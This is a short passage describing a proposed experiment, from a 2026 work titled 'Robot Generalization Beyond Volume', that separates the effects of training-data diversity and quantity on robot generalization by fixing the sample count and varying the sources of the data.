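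*Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) proposes a test that would better separate the effects of data diversity and quantity. It keeps the total number of training samples fixed and varies how many people, environments and objects they come from. The main score is the success rate on unseen combinations of objects, tasks and environments, weighted by how often each type appears in a sample of real deployment requests. If diversity matters more than volume, this score should rise as more people contribute data. To test a coverage coefficient similarly, researchers would have to calculate it for each training set in advance and check whether it ranks the resulting robots more accurately than a count of environments does.
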